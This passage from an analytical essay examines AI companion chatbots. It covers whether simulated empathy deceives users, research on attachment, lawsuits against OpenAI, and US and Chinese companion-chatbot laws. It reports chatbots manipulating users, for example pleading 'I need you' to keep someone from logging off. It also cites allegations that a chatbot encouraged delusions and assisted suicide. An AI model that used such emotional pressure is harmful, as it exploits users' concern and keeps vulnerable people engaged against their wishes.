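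The obvious answer to the charge of deception is that users know they are talking to a machine, so they are no more deceived than a cinema audience is by an actor's tears. Almost everyone in Cao and colleagues' interviews knew this, and most of Kirk and colleagues' participants still believed after a month that AI is not conscious. Some users also benefit from chatbots' sympathy. De Freitas and colleagues, who are critical of the industry, cite their own earlier finding that AI companions can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. In a survey of Replika users cited in *Illusions of Intimacy*, 3% credited the chatbot with easing suicidal thoughts. It would be hard to justify to these users a principle that would have denied them that sympathy.

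But knowing that a chatbot is artificial doesn't remove the effect. The interviewees disclosed more despite seeing the empathy as simulated, and one described having to "fake yourself into believing" in it for comfort. Participants who knew they were talking to a chatbot still took care not to hurt its feelings as they left. In the experiments with labelled replies, however, people felt less heard when they thought the author was an AI. None of the studies of attachment randomised what people knew, so they can't show how much stronger the effects would have been if users had been fooled.

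The knowledge is not entirely stable either. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with relationship-seeking versions raised people's ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points out of 100, and their belief that it really is conscious by 5 points. A single conversation did not raise that belief.

If people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing that its empathy is simulated, deception is probably not the main problem. It is wrong for a companion chatbot to say "I need you" to someone who is trying to log off, even if that person doesn't believe it, because the message uses their politeness and concern to pressure them to stay. The same sympathetic language might be harmless from a chatbot that lets them leave.

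### Lawsuits and laws

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The two studies from March 2025 can't help settle the claims about children, because both excluded anyone who reported being under 18.

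Legislators have mostly focused on disclosure and crises. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a similar crisis procedure, and a notice that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. For users known to be minors, operators must also give a reminder at least every three hours and suggest a break.

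The crisis procedures address failures like the "Goodbye" sent to a suicidal user. The reminders will probably do less to reduce reliance, since most users already know they are talking to an AI, though a prompt to take a break might interrupt a long session. As enacted, neither law expressly forbids a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult who wants to leave. By contrast, the draft rules on human-like AI services that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to exit and prohibited them from obstructing users who wanted to go.
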